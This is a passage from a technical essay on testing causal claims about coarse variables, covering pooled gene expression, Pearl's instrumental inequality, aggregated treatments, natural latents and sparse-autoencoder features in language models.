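This assumes that each coarse variable has its own fine variables. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes takes two particles with independent positions p and q and describes them instead by 2p + q and p + 2q, which have a correlation of 0.8. Spirtes argues that these new variables only redescribe the same positions at the same moment, so p and q do not cause them and are not hidden common causes.

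Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, discuss a similar case, the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The four numbers are dependent because they must add up to 24. Drawing the person's decision as a hidden common cause would wrongly suggest that somebody could set all four to seven hours.

### Genes in pooled cells

Biologists often measure gene activity in bulk, pooling RNA from many cells so that each measurement is a sum over those cells. In *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data*, Luo, Sun and Zhang (2026) ask which independences among genes still hold after pooling. Suppose gene Y influences genes X and Z in every cell and nothing else connects X and Z, so they are independent given Y within a cell.

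If both influences are linear, with X = αY + noise and Z = βY + noise, the independence survives. Adding up the cells gives

total X = α × total Y + total noise,

and similarly for Z. The values of Y in individual cells matter only through their total, which the biologist has measured.

Suppose instead that X and Z both respond to the square of Y, and that each sample contains two cells. If Y is 2 in both cells, its total is 4 and its squares add up to 8. If Y is 1 in one cell and 3 in the other, the total is still 4 but the squares add up to 10. Among samples with the same total Y, the more uneven ones therefore tend to have more of both X and Z, so X and Z are still correlated.

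Luo and colleagues prove a general condition for total X and total Z to be independent given total Y. Among samples with the same total Y, the cell values can still vary, which may change the probabilities of a given total X and a given total Z. The independence holds if and only if these two probabilities have zero covariance for every pair of totals. One linear influence is enough. For example, if X responds to the square of Y but Z responds linearly, uneven cell values raise total X but don't change total Z, so no correlation appears. The condition is therefore less strict than the paper's summary, which requires every relation to be linear.

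Luo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per setting to check how often a standard test found X and Z independent given Y. With linear influences, the rate was 94% before averaging over cells and 93% after. With nonlinear influences, it fell from 85% to 40%. When they took medians instead of means, the rate for linear influences fell from 96% to 26%. In a different graph, where X and Z are independent causes of Y, the test still found them independent after pooling in about 95% of runs in every setting. This was expected, because their independence doesn't depend on conditioning on Y.

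Luo and colleagues also examined eight real datasets, four from pooled cells and four from single cells, and found that most pairs of genes were far from linearly related. They take this as a warning against inferring causal graphs from pooled data. But the evidence from the pooled samples is indirect. In at least two of those datasets, they used logarithms of the RNA counts, which can make a linear relation between the counts look curved.

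### Back to the fine variables

A test on coarse variables can therefore fail either because the fine system contains a hidden common cause or an arrow that the hypothesis leaves out, or because the coarse-graining discarded detail that matters. We often can't tell which from the coarse records, because a hidden variable can affect them in the same way as the lost detail. For instance, a hidden cause that sets both X and Z would give exactly the same records of X, parity and Z as the copying chain.

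We can decide by repeating the test with the fine variables. In the parity example, X and Z become independent once we condition on Y itself, whereas a hidden common cause of X and Z would generally leave them correlated. In the shops, we can compare weeks with the same sales of each product. An ordinary week with 100 cheap sales and 120 expensive ones brings in $460, and so does a week in which Owner B reaches those figures, so the apparent confounding disappears. With the promotion running, the ordinary week brings in $570, because it has 220 promoted sales, but a week in which the owner forces the same full-price sales averages $560, because promoted sales stay at their usual 200. Here the mismatch remains because a common cause produces it.

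Conditioning on many fine variables takes a lot of data. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, study this problem in fields such as climate science, where one variable may be a whole map of sea temperatures. They propose scores that measure how well the independences among the aggregates agree with those among the full maps, and a procedure that adjusts the aggregation until the scores are good enough.

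In a neural network, researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by setting the fine variables directly. Suppose a coarse variable computed from ten activations fails to account for an input's influence on the output. Researchers can run the network on two different inputs while forcing all ten activations to the same values. If the outputs still differ, the input affects the output through a path that bypasses those activations. If the outputs agree for every pair of inputs, the influence passes through the ten activations and the coarse variable omits some of it.

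## Testing whether a claimed variable carries an input's whole effect

Researchers can't always set activations to chosen values, and they may have only past records of an input feature, a coarse variable and the output. Compatibility theory still offers a way to test whether the feature affects the output only through the coarse variable.

Suppose a company adds an instruction to be cautious to a random half of the first messages that users send to its language model. A monitor reads the model's activations and rates each request "safe" or "risky", and the model then answers or refuses. The company records the instruction (Z), the rating (X) and the response (Y), but deletes the messages. Somebody claims that the instruction affects refusals only by changing the rating. (The company and its figures are invented.)

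The rating is a coarse variable, and the causal graph treats it as recorded because the company has its value. The claim is then that the graph is Z → X → Y with a hidden common cause U of X and Y. U stands for the deleted message and the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. The graph has no arrow from Z to Y, and U is independent of Z because the company assigned the instruction at random.

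The rating should be drawn as an observed variable, even though interpretability papers often call such variables latent. If it were drawn as hidden, Evans's rules would reduce the graph to Z → Y, which allows any distribution, so there would be nothing to test.

### Pearl's inequality

The company's records look like this:

| | Safe, answered | Safe, refused | Risky, answered | Risky, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
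| Without the instruction | 70% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| With the instruction | 15% | 50% | 5% | 30% |

Because the assignment was random, these percentages describe what would happen to all the messages in each condition. 70% of messages would be rated safe and answered without the instruction, and 50% would be rated safe and refused with it. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of messages belong to both groups. For those messages, the instruction turns an answer into a refusal without changing the "safe" rating, so the claim is false.

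Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, proves the general rule. If the claim is true and the variables have finitely many values, then for every value x,

Σ_y max_z P(x, y | z) ≤ 1.

For each output y, we take the largest probability that x and y occur together under any value of z, then add these maximum probabilities. In the example, the sum for "safe" is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.

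To derive the rule, write the claim as two functions, x = g(z, u) and y = h(x, u). Fix a value x. A message u can produce x together with y only if h(x, u) = y. Since U is independent of Z, it follows that for every z,

P(x, y | z) ≤ P(h(x, U) = y).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on z, so it also bounds the largest value of the left-hand side over all z. The right-hand sides sum to 1 over all y, because h(x, u) is a single output for each message.

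Pearl calls this the instrumental inequality. In economics, Z is an "instrument" for X if it influences X, affects Y only through X, and is independent of the hidden causes of Y. He describes the inequality as a variant of Bell's for cases where one correlated variable, here X, may directly influence the other.

Checking whether Z and Y are independent given X can lead us to reject a true claim, because a hidden common cause of X and Y can make Z and Y dependent given X. For example, let z be a bit and u a fair coin. Suppose X is 1 if exactly one of z and u is 1, and the output Y is 1 if exactly one of X and u is 1. Y depends only on X and u, as claimed, yet it always equals z, even among cases with the same X. The instrumental inequality still holds, since its sum is ½ + ½ = 1 for each value of X.

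### One network and three claimed variables

In a simple example, a network receives one bit, z, with no other input and no noise. Two units, h₁ and h₂, copy z, and the output copies h₁. We can make the same claim about three different variables.

Let X be the exclusive-or of the two units. They never differ, so X is always 0 while the output follows z. The sum for X = 0 is

P(X = 0, Y = 0 | z = 0) + P(X = 0, Y = 1 | z = 1) = 1 + 1 = 2,

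so X doesn't carry the effect of z. But if we record the pair (h₁, h₂) instead, the sum is 1 for each pair that occurs, and the detailed graph passes. Nothing bypasses the two units, and there is no hidden common cause. The exclusive-or simply discards the bit that the output uses. Adding a hidden common cause of X and Y wouldn't rescue the claim either, because the inequality already allows for one.

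Now let X be h₁. In the records, z, X and Y are always equal, so each sum is 1. The claim passes, and it is true.

Finally, let X be h₂, which has no outgoing connection. The records are the same as for h₁, so this claim passes too, although it is false. No test that uses only these records could distinguish the two cases, but an intervention can. When z is 1, setting h₁ to 0 changes the output to 0, while setting h₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1.

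A sum above 1 therefore refutes the claim, provided Z is independent of whatever else affects X and Y. A sum of 1 or less shows only that some mechanism of the claimed kind could have produced the records.

Like h₅ in the toy adder, h₂ carries information that the network never uses. Language models can also contain such variables. *Representation Without Control* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues showing that a direction in a model's activations can encode a variable without controlling the model's choices, and recommends steering the model along the direction as well as reading it. Steering can also mislead, as with parasite features, so *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls for more evidence than successful steering to support a claim that the model represents a concept.

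### When the inequality can fail

In the sum for a given x, the terms that use the same z add up to at most P(x | z), so the whole sum can't exceed the total of P(x | z) over all values of z. For the safe rating this total is 80% + 65% = 145%, so this bound doesn't rule out a violation. For h₂ = 0 it is 100% + 0% = 100%, so a violation is impossible whatever the output is.

With two values of Z, a violation requires X to take one value in more than half of cases, averaged over the two conditions. A rating that split the messages evenly would therefore always pass. The test works best when X rarely changes with Z, and *Testing Mechanisms* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) reports the same for closely related tests. If the input could have changed X in every case, the test cannot find a violation. This is a problem for interpretability because researchers naturally propose variables that closely track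 the input feature, and those are the hardest to refute.

A variable with very many values is also hard to refute, since each value is rare. Pearl conjectured that the instrument graph allows every distribution if X is continuous, and *Non-testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (2018) proves it. The reason resembles the codebook problem with alignment maps. For any given message, a continuous X can take a slightly different value for each z. X and the message together then determine z, so the output can depend on z in any way while formally depending only on X and U.

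If Z, X and Y each have two values, a distribution that passes is always compatible with the graph, according to results that Wang, Robins and Richardson (2016), in *On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model*, cite. This is no longer true if Z has three values, as *Graphical methods for inequality constraints in marginalized DAGs* (2012) notes, crediting Bonet. For example, suppose the company tries three instructions with these results:

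- With instruction A, every message is rated safe, and the model refuses half of them.
- With instruction B, the model answers every message, and half are rated safe.
- With instruction C, half of the messages are rated safe and answered, and the other half are rated risky and refused.

All the sums equal 1, so the records satisfy Pearl's inequality, but the claim is still false. The model refuses half of the messages under A. If the claim were true, it would have to refuse these messages whenever they are rated safe. It answers them under B, so they would have to be rated risky there, and the model would have to answer them whenever they are rated risky. Under C, each of these messages would then have to be either rated safe and refused or rated risky and answered, but neither combination occurs. The method of Sachs and colleagues would list the constraints that Pearl's inequality misses,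 because this graph has only one hidden cause.

### What a failure shows

The test becomes stronger if we assume that the instruction never changes a rating from risky to safe. Then every message rated safe with the instruction is also rated safe without it. If the rating carried the whole effect, the model would refuse these messages in both conditions or in neither, so "safe, refused" could not be more common with the instruction than without it. In the records, "safe, refused" rises from 10% without the instruction to 50% with it. So at least 40% of messages, twice the share we could show before, have the same rating in both conditions but a different response.

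Kwon and Roth use this stronger version on an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where most men underestimated how many other men accepted women working outside the home. The experimenters told a random group of men the true figure, then let all the men choose between signing their wives up for a job-search service and taking a gift card. More of the wives in the informed group later applied for jobs. If the service explained the whole effect, the share of wives who applied without being signed up should have been no higher in the informed group than in the other group. It was higher, by a statistically significant amount at the 5% level. Kwon and Roth estimate that the information affected at least 11% of the women who would not have been signed up whether or not their husbands were informed.

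In a second experiment, therapy for new mothers improved their economic outcomes. Kwon and Roth reject the claim that the presence of a grandmother in the home explains the whole effect, and they reject the same claim about the quality of the mother's relationship with her husband. They can't reject the claim that the two together explain it. This doesn't show that the two together do explain the whole effect, because a claim about a variable that records more can also be harder to refute.

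Both experiments assigned the treatment at random. Without randomisation, a failed test could mean that Z isn't independent of the hidden causes. Wang and colleagues tested whether growing up near a college affects men's earnings only through education after high school. Using data on 3,010 men and adjusting only for experience, they rejected the claim. Growing up near a college might raise earnings in some other way, or the men who did so might already have been more motivated. After they also adjusted for race and region, the test no longer rejected the claim. But this divided the men into 819 groups, with fewer than four men per group on average, so the test probably had little chance of detecting a problem.

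The same concern applies to prompts. If Z is whether a prompt mentions a doctor, ordinary prompts that mention one will differ in many other ways from those that don't, and those differences could produce a sum above 1. Researchers can avoid this by adding the mention to randomly chosen prompts.

A failure also doesn't show that the effect bypasses the activations behind X, because X may omit detail that matters, as the label "cheap" did for the insurance plans. For example, the monitor might reduce a continuous risk score to two ratings while the model's response depends on the score itself. Kwon and Roth point out that their test remains valid for a binned mediator only if changes within a bin don't affect the outcome. The failure still correctly shows that the two-valued rating doesn't carry the input's whole effect.

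*Instrumental variables with treatment clusters* (Nibbering, Oosterveen and Silva, 2026) describes the same problem in studies that group university courses into STEM and non-STEM. Suppose a student enrols in physics if offered a place in physics, and in engineering if offered a place outside STEM. The offer changes the student's course, and perhaps later earnings, but the recorded group is STEM in both cases. The usual assumption that a STEM offer never pushes anyone out of STEM doesn't exclude such students. The paper gives further checks, but these need data on individual courses.

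### What an estimate means when the treatment is an aggregate

Economists mostly use instruments to estimate effects. In a linear model, they divide the effect of Z on Y by the effect of Z on X. If a law adds half a year of schooling on average and raises wages by 4%, the estimate is 8% per year of schooling. Hidden causes of both schooling and wages don't bias this estimate, because the law is independent of them.

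Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, ask what such an estimate means if the treatment is a total of several unrecorded components. If αⱼ is the weight of component j in the total, βⱼ its effect on the outcome and δⱼ the instrument's effect on it, the method estimates

Σⱼ βⱼδⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼδⱼ.

The estimated effect of schooling depends on which components of schooling the instrument changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of kindergarten raises later wages by 2% and a year of high school raises them by 8%. Using a law that adds only high school as the instrument gives an estimate of 8% per year, while using one that adds equal amounts of both gives 5%. Either estimate would overstate the benefit of lengthening kindergarten, which is 2% per year.

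Tsao and colleagues identify two main cases in which the estimate correctly predicts a policy's effect. In the first, every component has the same effect per unit of the total, so a year of kindergarten has the same effect as a year of high school. In the second, the policy changes the components in the same proportions as the instrument did. They consider the first a strong assumption and the second contrived, since a policymaker who never recorded the components could match the proportions only by luck.

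They also show that, in a linear model with normally distributed noise, aggregation can look exactly like a direct effect of the instrument. If the other influences on the two kinds of schooling are equally variable, the records from the high-school law match a model in which any year of schooling raises wages by 5% and the law itself adds another 3% for each year it provides. The law has no such direct effect, but Pearl's inequality can't detect the discrepancy because any three jointly normal variables are compatible with the instrument graph.

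Comparing two instruments may help. If the high-school law gives 8% and another law gives 5%, something is wrong with the simple model. But two laws that both add only high school would both give 8%, so agreement doesn't show that the components have equal effects. In simulations with 1,000 observations, Tsao and colleagues found that a standard version of this comparison rarely detected unequal effects at the strict 1% level when either instrument only weakly influenced the total.

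Randomising the treatment itself doesn't remove the ambiguity. Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, consider the number of enrichment activities a child does. Suppose homework improves a child's skills by 5 points, and music and sports by 1 point each. If the children with one activity all do homework and those with two all do music and sports, the second group scores 3 points lower, although every activity helps. Comparisons like this, where a higher total includes less of some component, made up at least 30–40% of the weight in some of their estimates from real data. Estimates that excluded these comparisons were about twice as large.

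Losing detail doesn't always invalidate an instrument. *The impact of coarsening an exposure on partial identifiability* (Gabriel, Sachs and Sjölander, 2024) considers a treatment with zero, one or two doses, where the coarse variable records only whether a person took any. The instrument is still valid for the coarse variable if it changes whether people take a dose but doesn't change the ratio of one dose to two among people with the same hidden characteristics. Even then, "make everyone take some" is ambiguous, like setting total cholesterol to medium, because each person could take one dose or two.

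In a neural network, the total might be the summed activity of two units, one of which influences the output much more strongly than the other. A prompt feature that mainly activates the stronger unit would give a large estimate of the total's effect. Raising both units equally would have a smaller effect than estimated.

### With access to the network

If the company had kept the messages, it could run each one with and without the instruction, using the same random numbers both times. A single message that got the same rating but a different response would refute the claim. This test can detect failures that the inequality misses. Suppose X copies a fair coin u and the output copies z. The records look exactly like those from the earlier network with a coin, where the claim was true, so no test based on Z, X and Y alone can reject the claim here. But if we record u and change only z, X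 stays the same and the output changes.

Paired runs still can't show that h₂ doesn't carry the effect, because h₂ changes every time z does. Showing this requires holding h₂ fixed while z changes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) divides the total effect of changing an input into a part through the chosen component, a part that bypasses it, and an interaction. To measure the part that bypasses h₂, we run the network on z = 1 with h₂ set to its value for z = 0. The output is 1, the same as when h₂ isn't held fixed, so the whole effect bypasses h₂. Setting h₁ to its value for z = 0 instead gives an output of 0, so none of the effect bypasses h₁.

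Because the units interact, one such run can be misleading. Suppose the output is 1 only if h₁ and h₂ are both 1, and somebody claims that h₁ carries the whole effect. If we run the network on z = 1 with h₁ set to 0, the output is 0, so z seems to affect the output only through h₁. But if we hold h₁ at 1 and change z, the output still changes, because h₂ changes. The claim requires z to have no effect at any fixed value of X, so researchers have to check each value on many prompts.

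Some networks are designed so that the claimed variables carry the input's whole effect. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a network whose output depends only on a set of concept representations, so the input affects the output only through them. This guarantee applies to the whole set of representations, but not to yes-or-no labels computed from them.

The inequality therefore adds little for someone who can run the network and change its activations. It is worth using when the prompts or the model are no longer available, as long as somebody randomised the input feature and recorded a coarse variable with few values. It needs only a table of counts, so a researcher with old records of a thousand yes-or-no variables could quickly rule out some of them as complete explanations, after allowing for the false alarms that a thousand tests will produce. The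 test would not rule out the variables that track the input most closely, even if the network doesn't use them.

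## A coin's bias and its observed frequency

Temperature is easy to distinguish from the busyness of five kiosks, but a coin's bias is harder to distinguish from its frequency of heads because the two usually have almost the same value.

Suppose a bag holds coins with every bias from 0 to 1, all equally common, where a coin's bias is its chance of landing heads. We draw one coin, flip it 1,000 times and record each flip. The bias is a hidden common cause of the flips, so they are correlated. The first flip is heads half the time, but when it is, the second is heads two thirds of the time, because a head makes it more likely that we drew a coin that favours heads. The frequency of heads is a coarse variable, since we calculate it by counting the heads among the recorded flips.

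Over 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the frequency of heads typically differs from the bias by about √(0.25/1,000), or 0.016, so each is a good estimate of the other. If 700 of the 1,000 flips land heads, we can be 95% sure that the bias is between about 0.67 and 0.73. If we could flip the coin forever, the frequency would converge to the bias, and the records would determine both.

Interventions still separate them. Suppose a fair coin gives 500 heads, and somebody changes 200 of the recorded tails to heads. The frequency rises to 0.7, but the coin is still fair, and the next 1,000 flips will give about 500 heads. If the coin had produced 700 heads by itself, we would expect about 700 in the next batch too. In the usual notation,

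P(next batch | frequency = 0.7) ≠ P(next batch | do(frequency = 0.7)).

This mismatch is real confounding, unlike Owner B's, because the bias influences both batches. Bending the coin before the first flip to make its bias 0.7 would raise the number of heads in both.

### Natural latents

Two people can make the same predictions but explain them with different unobserved variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when they can translate between their explanations. The paper uses two conditions on an unobserved variable Λ and two recorded variables, X₁ and X₂.

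- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Either condition may hold approximately. Approximate redundancy means that knowing either X₁ or X₂ alone leaves little uncertainty about Λ, measured in bits of entropy.

Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. It meets the redundancy condition only roughly, because the frequency of heads in 500 flips of a fair coin typically differs from the bias by about 0.022.

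The overall frequency also comes close to redundancy, but it fails mediation. If we know that 700 of the 1,000 flips were heads and that the first half had 360, the second half must have had 340. The first half's frequency does mediate exactly, because the order of the flips within that half gives no further information about the second half. But this frequency only summarizes recorded flips and doesn't influence the second half, so a variable can mediate without being a cause.

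We could round the bias to the nearest tenth to improve the redundancy, but this weakens mediation. The rounded bias matches the rounded frequency of either half about 86% of the time. Among coins whose bias rounds to 0.5, however, the frequencies in the two halves still have a correlation of about 0.6. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent between two halves of 1,000 rolls, but they offer this as an intuition and don't calculate the errors.

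Both conditions hold exactly in the simpler case where the bag contains only two-headed and two-tailed coins. Either half of the flips then reveals the coin's type, and given the type, the halves are independent because every outcome is fixed.

### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that any variable that meets the mediation condition determines any variable that meets the redundancy condition. To prove the exact version, suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and we can calculate a variable R from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Given Λ, the value of R calculated from X₁ is independent of the value calculated from X₂. These values are always equal, so R is independent of itself given Λ. A variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Λ determines R.

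They illustrate the approximate version with two batches of 1,000 flips from the first bag. The bias mediates between the batches, and R is whether most flips in the first batch were heads. Someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R on average, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to one half. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about R.

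Suppose two people agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and each has an unobserved variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. The first person can be certain that her variable is a function of the other person's, whatever that is, exactly when hers is a natural latent. Redundancy is necessary because her variable must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Each of these trivially mediates, so the other person could use either one as his variable.

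The theorem does not determine the direction of causation. With the two-faced coins, the type of coin and the result of the first flip are both natural latents. Each determines the other, so they are interchangeable under the theorem. But only the type of coin affects the second half of the flips, and changing the recorded result of the first flip would change neither. Wentworth and Lorell use graphs only to state how a distribution factorises, and the same distribution can factorise along graphs with different arrows.

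Their example of a gas shows that a natural latent can also be a coarse variable. At equilibrium, one can determine the gas's temperature almost exactly from any one of its well-separated parts, and given the temperature, the detailed states of those parts are nearly independent. The temperature is made up of the molecules' motion, unlike the coin's bias, which is not made up of the flips.

In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, its authors concede that the guarantee can fail if the two people's predictions agree only approximately. They also report a fatal flaw in their announced proof that the results extend to latents the recorded variables don't determine, so that question remains open.

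### Variables that generate the data and can be read off it

Causal representation learning usually starts from the assumption that high-level variables generate the data. The positions of a lamp and a ball, for example, determine the pixels of an image:

x = g(z),

where z lists the high-level variables and x the pixels. Researchers often also assume that g is invertible, so that the pixels determine the positions. The variables in z then resemble the bias of a coin that we have flipped forever. We can calculate them from the records, but they are upstream, and painting over the ball in the image would not move the ball.

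Even under these assumptions, it may be impossible to recover z from the images alone. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and follow the same bell curve, centered at zero. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are then also independent and follow that bell curve. Together they determine the image just as well, so either pair could have generated the images. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) states the general result that nobody can separate latent causal factors using observational data without structural assumptions or interventions.

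Pairs of images taken before and after an intervention can distinguish z₁ and z₂ from their sum and difference. If the intervention changes only z₁, both the sum and the difference change.

*On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) proves how much can be learned from such pairs when each intervention may change several variables and nobody records which ones. Brehmer and colleagues had earlier recovered the whole causal graph, but they needed a separate intervention on every variable. Li and colleagues assume that an intervention cuts its targets off from their usual causes, that the graph shows every independence among the variables, that the variables are continuous, and that g is smooth.

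In their example there are five variables. One kind of intervention sets variable 3, another sets 3 and 4, and another sets 4 and 5. Because 5 influences 3 and 3 influences 4, the changes can spread:

| Variables the intervention sets | Variables that change | Variables that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 and 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |

Variables 1 and 2 never change, and 3 and 4 always change together. The main theorem therefore identifies the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} and the arrows between them. It isolates variable 5 even though nobody intervened on 5 alone. If variable 3 is a single number, another theorem isolates it too, because variable 3 is set by both of the interventions that leave 1, 2 and 5 unchanged. But that theorem does not recover the arrows between 3 and the other variables.

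The result is a coarser causal model, which Li and colleagues call an abstraction of the true one. They prove that unlimited data would determine this model but leave a practical way of learning it to future work. The theorem also assumes that the variables generate the data, so it can't be used to test whether they do.

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) gives the true variable and the learned one separate nodes in the graph, which avoids some confusion. An arrow runs from the true variable to the learned one, which is treated as a measurement, much as the frequency of heads measures a coin's bias. The learned variable is valid for a particular calculation if using it in place of the true variable gives the same answer. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) adds that a researcher who only wants to estimate an effect may not need to recover the true variables at all. But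 editing the learned variable does not change the true variable or its causes, just as rewriting the recorded flips does not change the coin's bias.

### Two readings of a sparse-autoencoder feature

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few learned components, invite the same confusion. The usual motivation for training them is that a language model encodes many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. As *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) explains, if this is right, then finding the directions and their strengths is a problem of "dictionary learning". Each list of activations x is a weighted sum

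x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions and most of the strengths f are 0. In this picture, the features are sources of the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, supposes that a sparse latent process generates the activations. It calls an autoencoder identifiable if training recovers the true directions and strengths, apart from their order and scale.

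A trained autoencoder works in the opposite direction. Its encoder calculates strengths from the activations:

z = σ(W(x − b)),

where W and b are learned numbers and σ sets most of the results to 0. Its decoder then multiplies each direction by its calculated strength and adds them up, to give an approximation x̂ of the original activations. In the version that *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) describes, training minimises

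‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

which penalises both errors in the approximation and large total strength. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, defines a feature as "an activation computed by a single latent neuron". On this reading, a feature is a coarse variable, like the frequency of heads. The network's previous layer produces the activations, and the encoder's output has no part in producing them.

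The calculated strengths need not match the strengths that generated the activations, even if the autoencoder has the right directions. Take a layer with two activations and three directions:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

The activations (1.6, 0.8) equal 1 × d₁ + 1 × d₃, but they also equal 1.6 × d₁ + 0.8 × d₂. Both descriptions are exact and use two directions. Even if the activations arose from the second, an encoder that favours a small total strength will produce the first, because its strengths add up to 2 instead of 2.4.

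This ambiguity matters only for some claims. The claim that a feature is active on a given prompt requires only the computed reading, because we can check it by running the encoder.

The claim that two training runs found the same features also concerns computed variables, and researchers can check it by comparing the runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that learning the same directions in both runs does not guarantee the same features. For some sets of directions, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well but activate different features, with different strengths, on some inputs.

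They also give a condition under which the strengths are nearly unique. For combinations of features that occur together in practice, the size of the decoder's output must stay close to the size of the strengths:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where D turns strengths into activations and δ is small. The toy layer violates this. Subtracting the first description from the second leaves strengths of (0.6, 0.8, −1), which D turns into (0, 0). The condition must cover such differences because a nonzero difference that D turns into zero means that two descriptions fit the same activations. Nelson and colleagues changed the architecture and training of a standard autoencoder to bring it closer to meeting the condition, and found that its features became more stable and its reconstructions more accurate.

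The claim that an autoencoder has recovered the model's true features needs the source reading. Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can evaluate this claim without access to the true features. Comparing two runs can reveal that at least one failed, if they disagree, but it can't show that both succeeded. Two encoders can make the same mistake, just as two people counting the same altered records will agree on the frequency of heads. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyzes a theoretical setting in which the true features are known, and finds that the autoencoder may shrink or miss some of them when too many are active at once.

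Researchers have to intervene to show that a feature affects the model's output, but they don't need to assume that the feature generated the activations. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that they can remove individual features to test their effects. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* reports that studies that add directions to the activations have found that some directions control the model's behaviour. But as with other coarse variables, the result can depend on how researchers change the activations. In the toy layer, removing d₁ from the first description leaves (0.6, 0.8), while removing it from the second leaves (0, 0.8). So "the effect of removing feature 1" may differ between two autoencoders with identical directions. A successful intervention can also mislead researchers about what the model normally does, as with the alignment map that appeared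 to find Llama's carry digit.

The source reading is true by construction in one kind of network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes recent work by Chen and colleagues that fine-tunes a language model around a fixed autoencoder, so that its activations have to be sparse sums of the decoder's directions. If the decoder's output replaces the original activations, the strengths calculated from those original activations cause the activations that later layers receive. This doesn't make the strengths concepts in the world, or variables that the original model used.

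### Common factors and composites

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether a summary of test scores stands for something that causes the scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman attributed this to a general ability, *g*. In a common-factor model, each score is

Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ,

where η is the unobserved factor, λᵢ is the strength of its influence on test i, and εᵢ is noise. Here η has the role of the coin's bias. A composite is instead a weighted sum of the scores,

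c = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + …,

so it has the role of the frequency.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. Several poor thermometers agree because the temperature influences all of them, and psychologists call this the reflective interpretation of a latent variable. In the formative interpretation, the variable is like an economic index, which summarises many figures but doesn't cause them.

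"Formative" can also describe a variable that the recorded quantities cause together with other, unrecorded influences. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, distinguishes such variables from composites. The records don't determine a variable of this kind, but if we remove the unrecorded influences, it becomes an index. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* (2018) objects that in many such models nothing observable is an effect of the variable alone, so it is unclear what real attribute the variable refers to.

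We may not be able to tell which interpretation is right from correlations among the tests. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed a rival to *g*, in which any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes. If each process served only two tests, the processes would be pairwise hidden causes, as in the triangle game. Van der Maas and colleagues favour a model in which abilities strengthen one another; for example, better language improves reasoning and vice versa. If the interactions are equally strong, this model predicts exactly the same covariances as a factor that influences every test equally, even though the model contains no common cause.

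The same uncertainty affects measures built from text. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* (2026) audits an index that adds up six kinds of word counts. It concludes that its data are not enough to determine whether the counts reflect one underlying attribute or simply make up the index. It also warns that findings about the supposed attribute don't automatically apply to the published total.

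Data on a further variable can sometimes rule out the common-factor interpretation. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, consider the claim that any connection between the scores and other variables runs only through η. If this is true, then for any other variable Z and any two of its values, the differences in average scores must satisfy

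(difference in Xᵢ) / λᵢ = (difference in Xⱼ) / λⱼ.

This holds because Z can be related to the scores only through η, so each side equals the difference in the average value of η. If η influences one test twice as strongly as another, a training programme that works only through η must raise the first score twice as much as the second. If it raises only the second, the claim is false, even if the factor model fits the correlations well.

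Similarly, bending the coin raises the chance of heads equally on every flip, but rewriting the first hundred results doesn't affect any other flip.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their test to a life-satisfaction questionnaire and later deaths among its respondents. They found strong evidence against the claim that a single factor accounts for the connection between the answers and mortality. The individual answers might reflect separate causes of death, or there might be several underlying factors, but the test can't distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers don't need to adjust for common causes of η and death to use the test, because the equation would have to hold even if such causes existed.

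The same reasoning applies to activations. Suppose we claim that a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) generates two activations, apart from independent noise. Then any change to the prompts that works only through the feature must change the average activations in the ratio 3 to 4. If adding a word raises both averages by 0.5, the claim is false. But a sparse autoencoder usually has many more directions than there are activations. In the toy layer, changing the strengths of all three features can produce any change in the two averages, so this test could not refute the claim that those features generated the activations.
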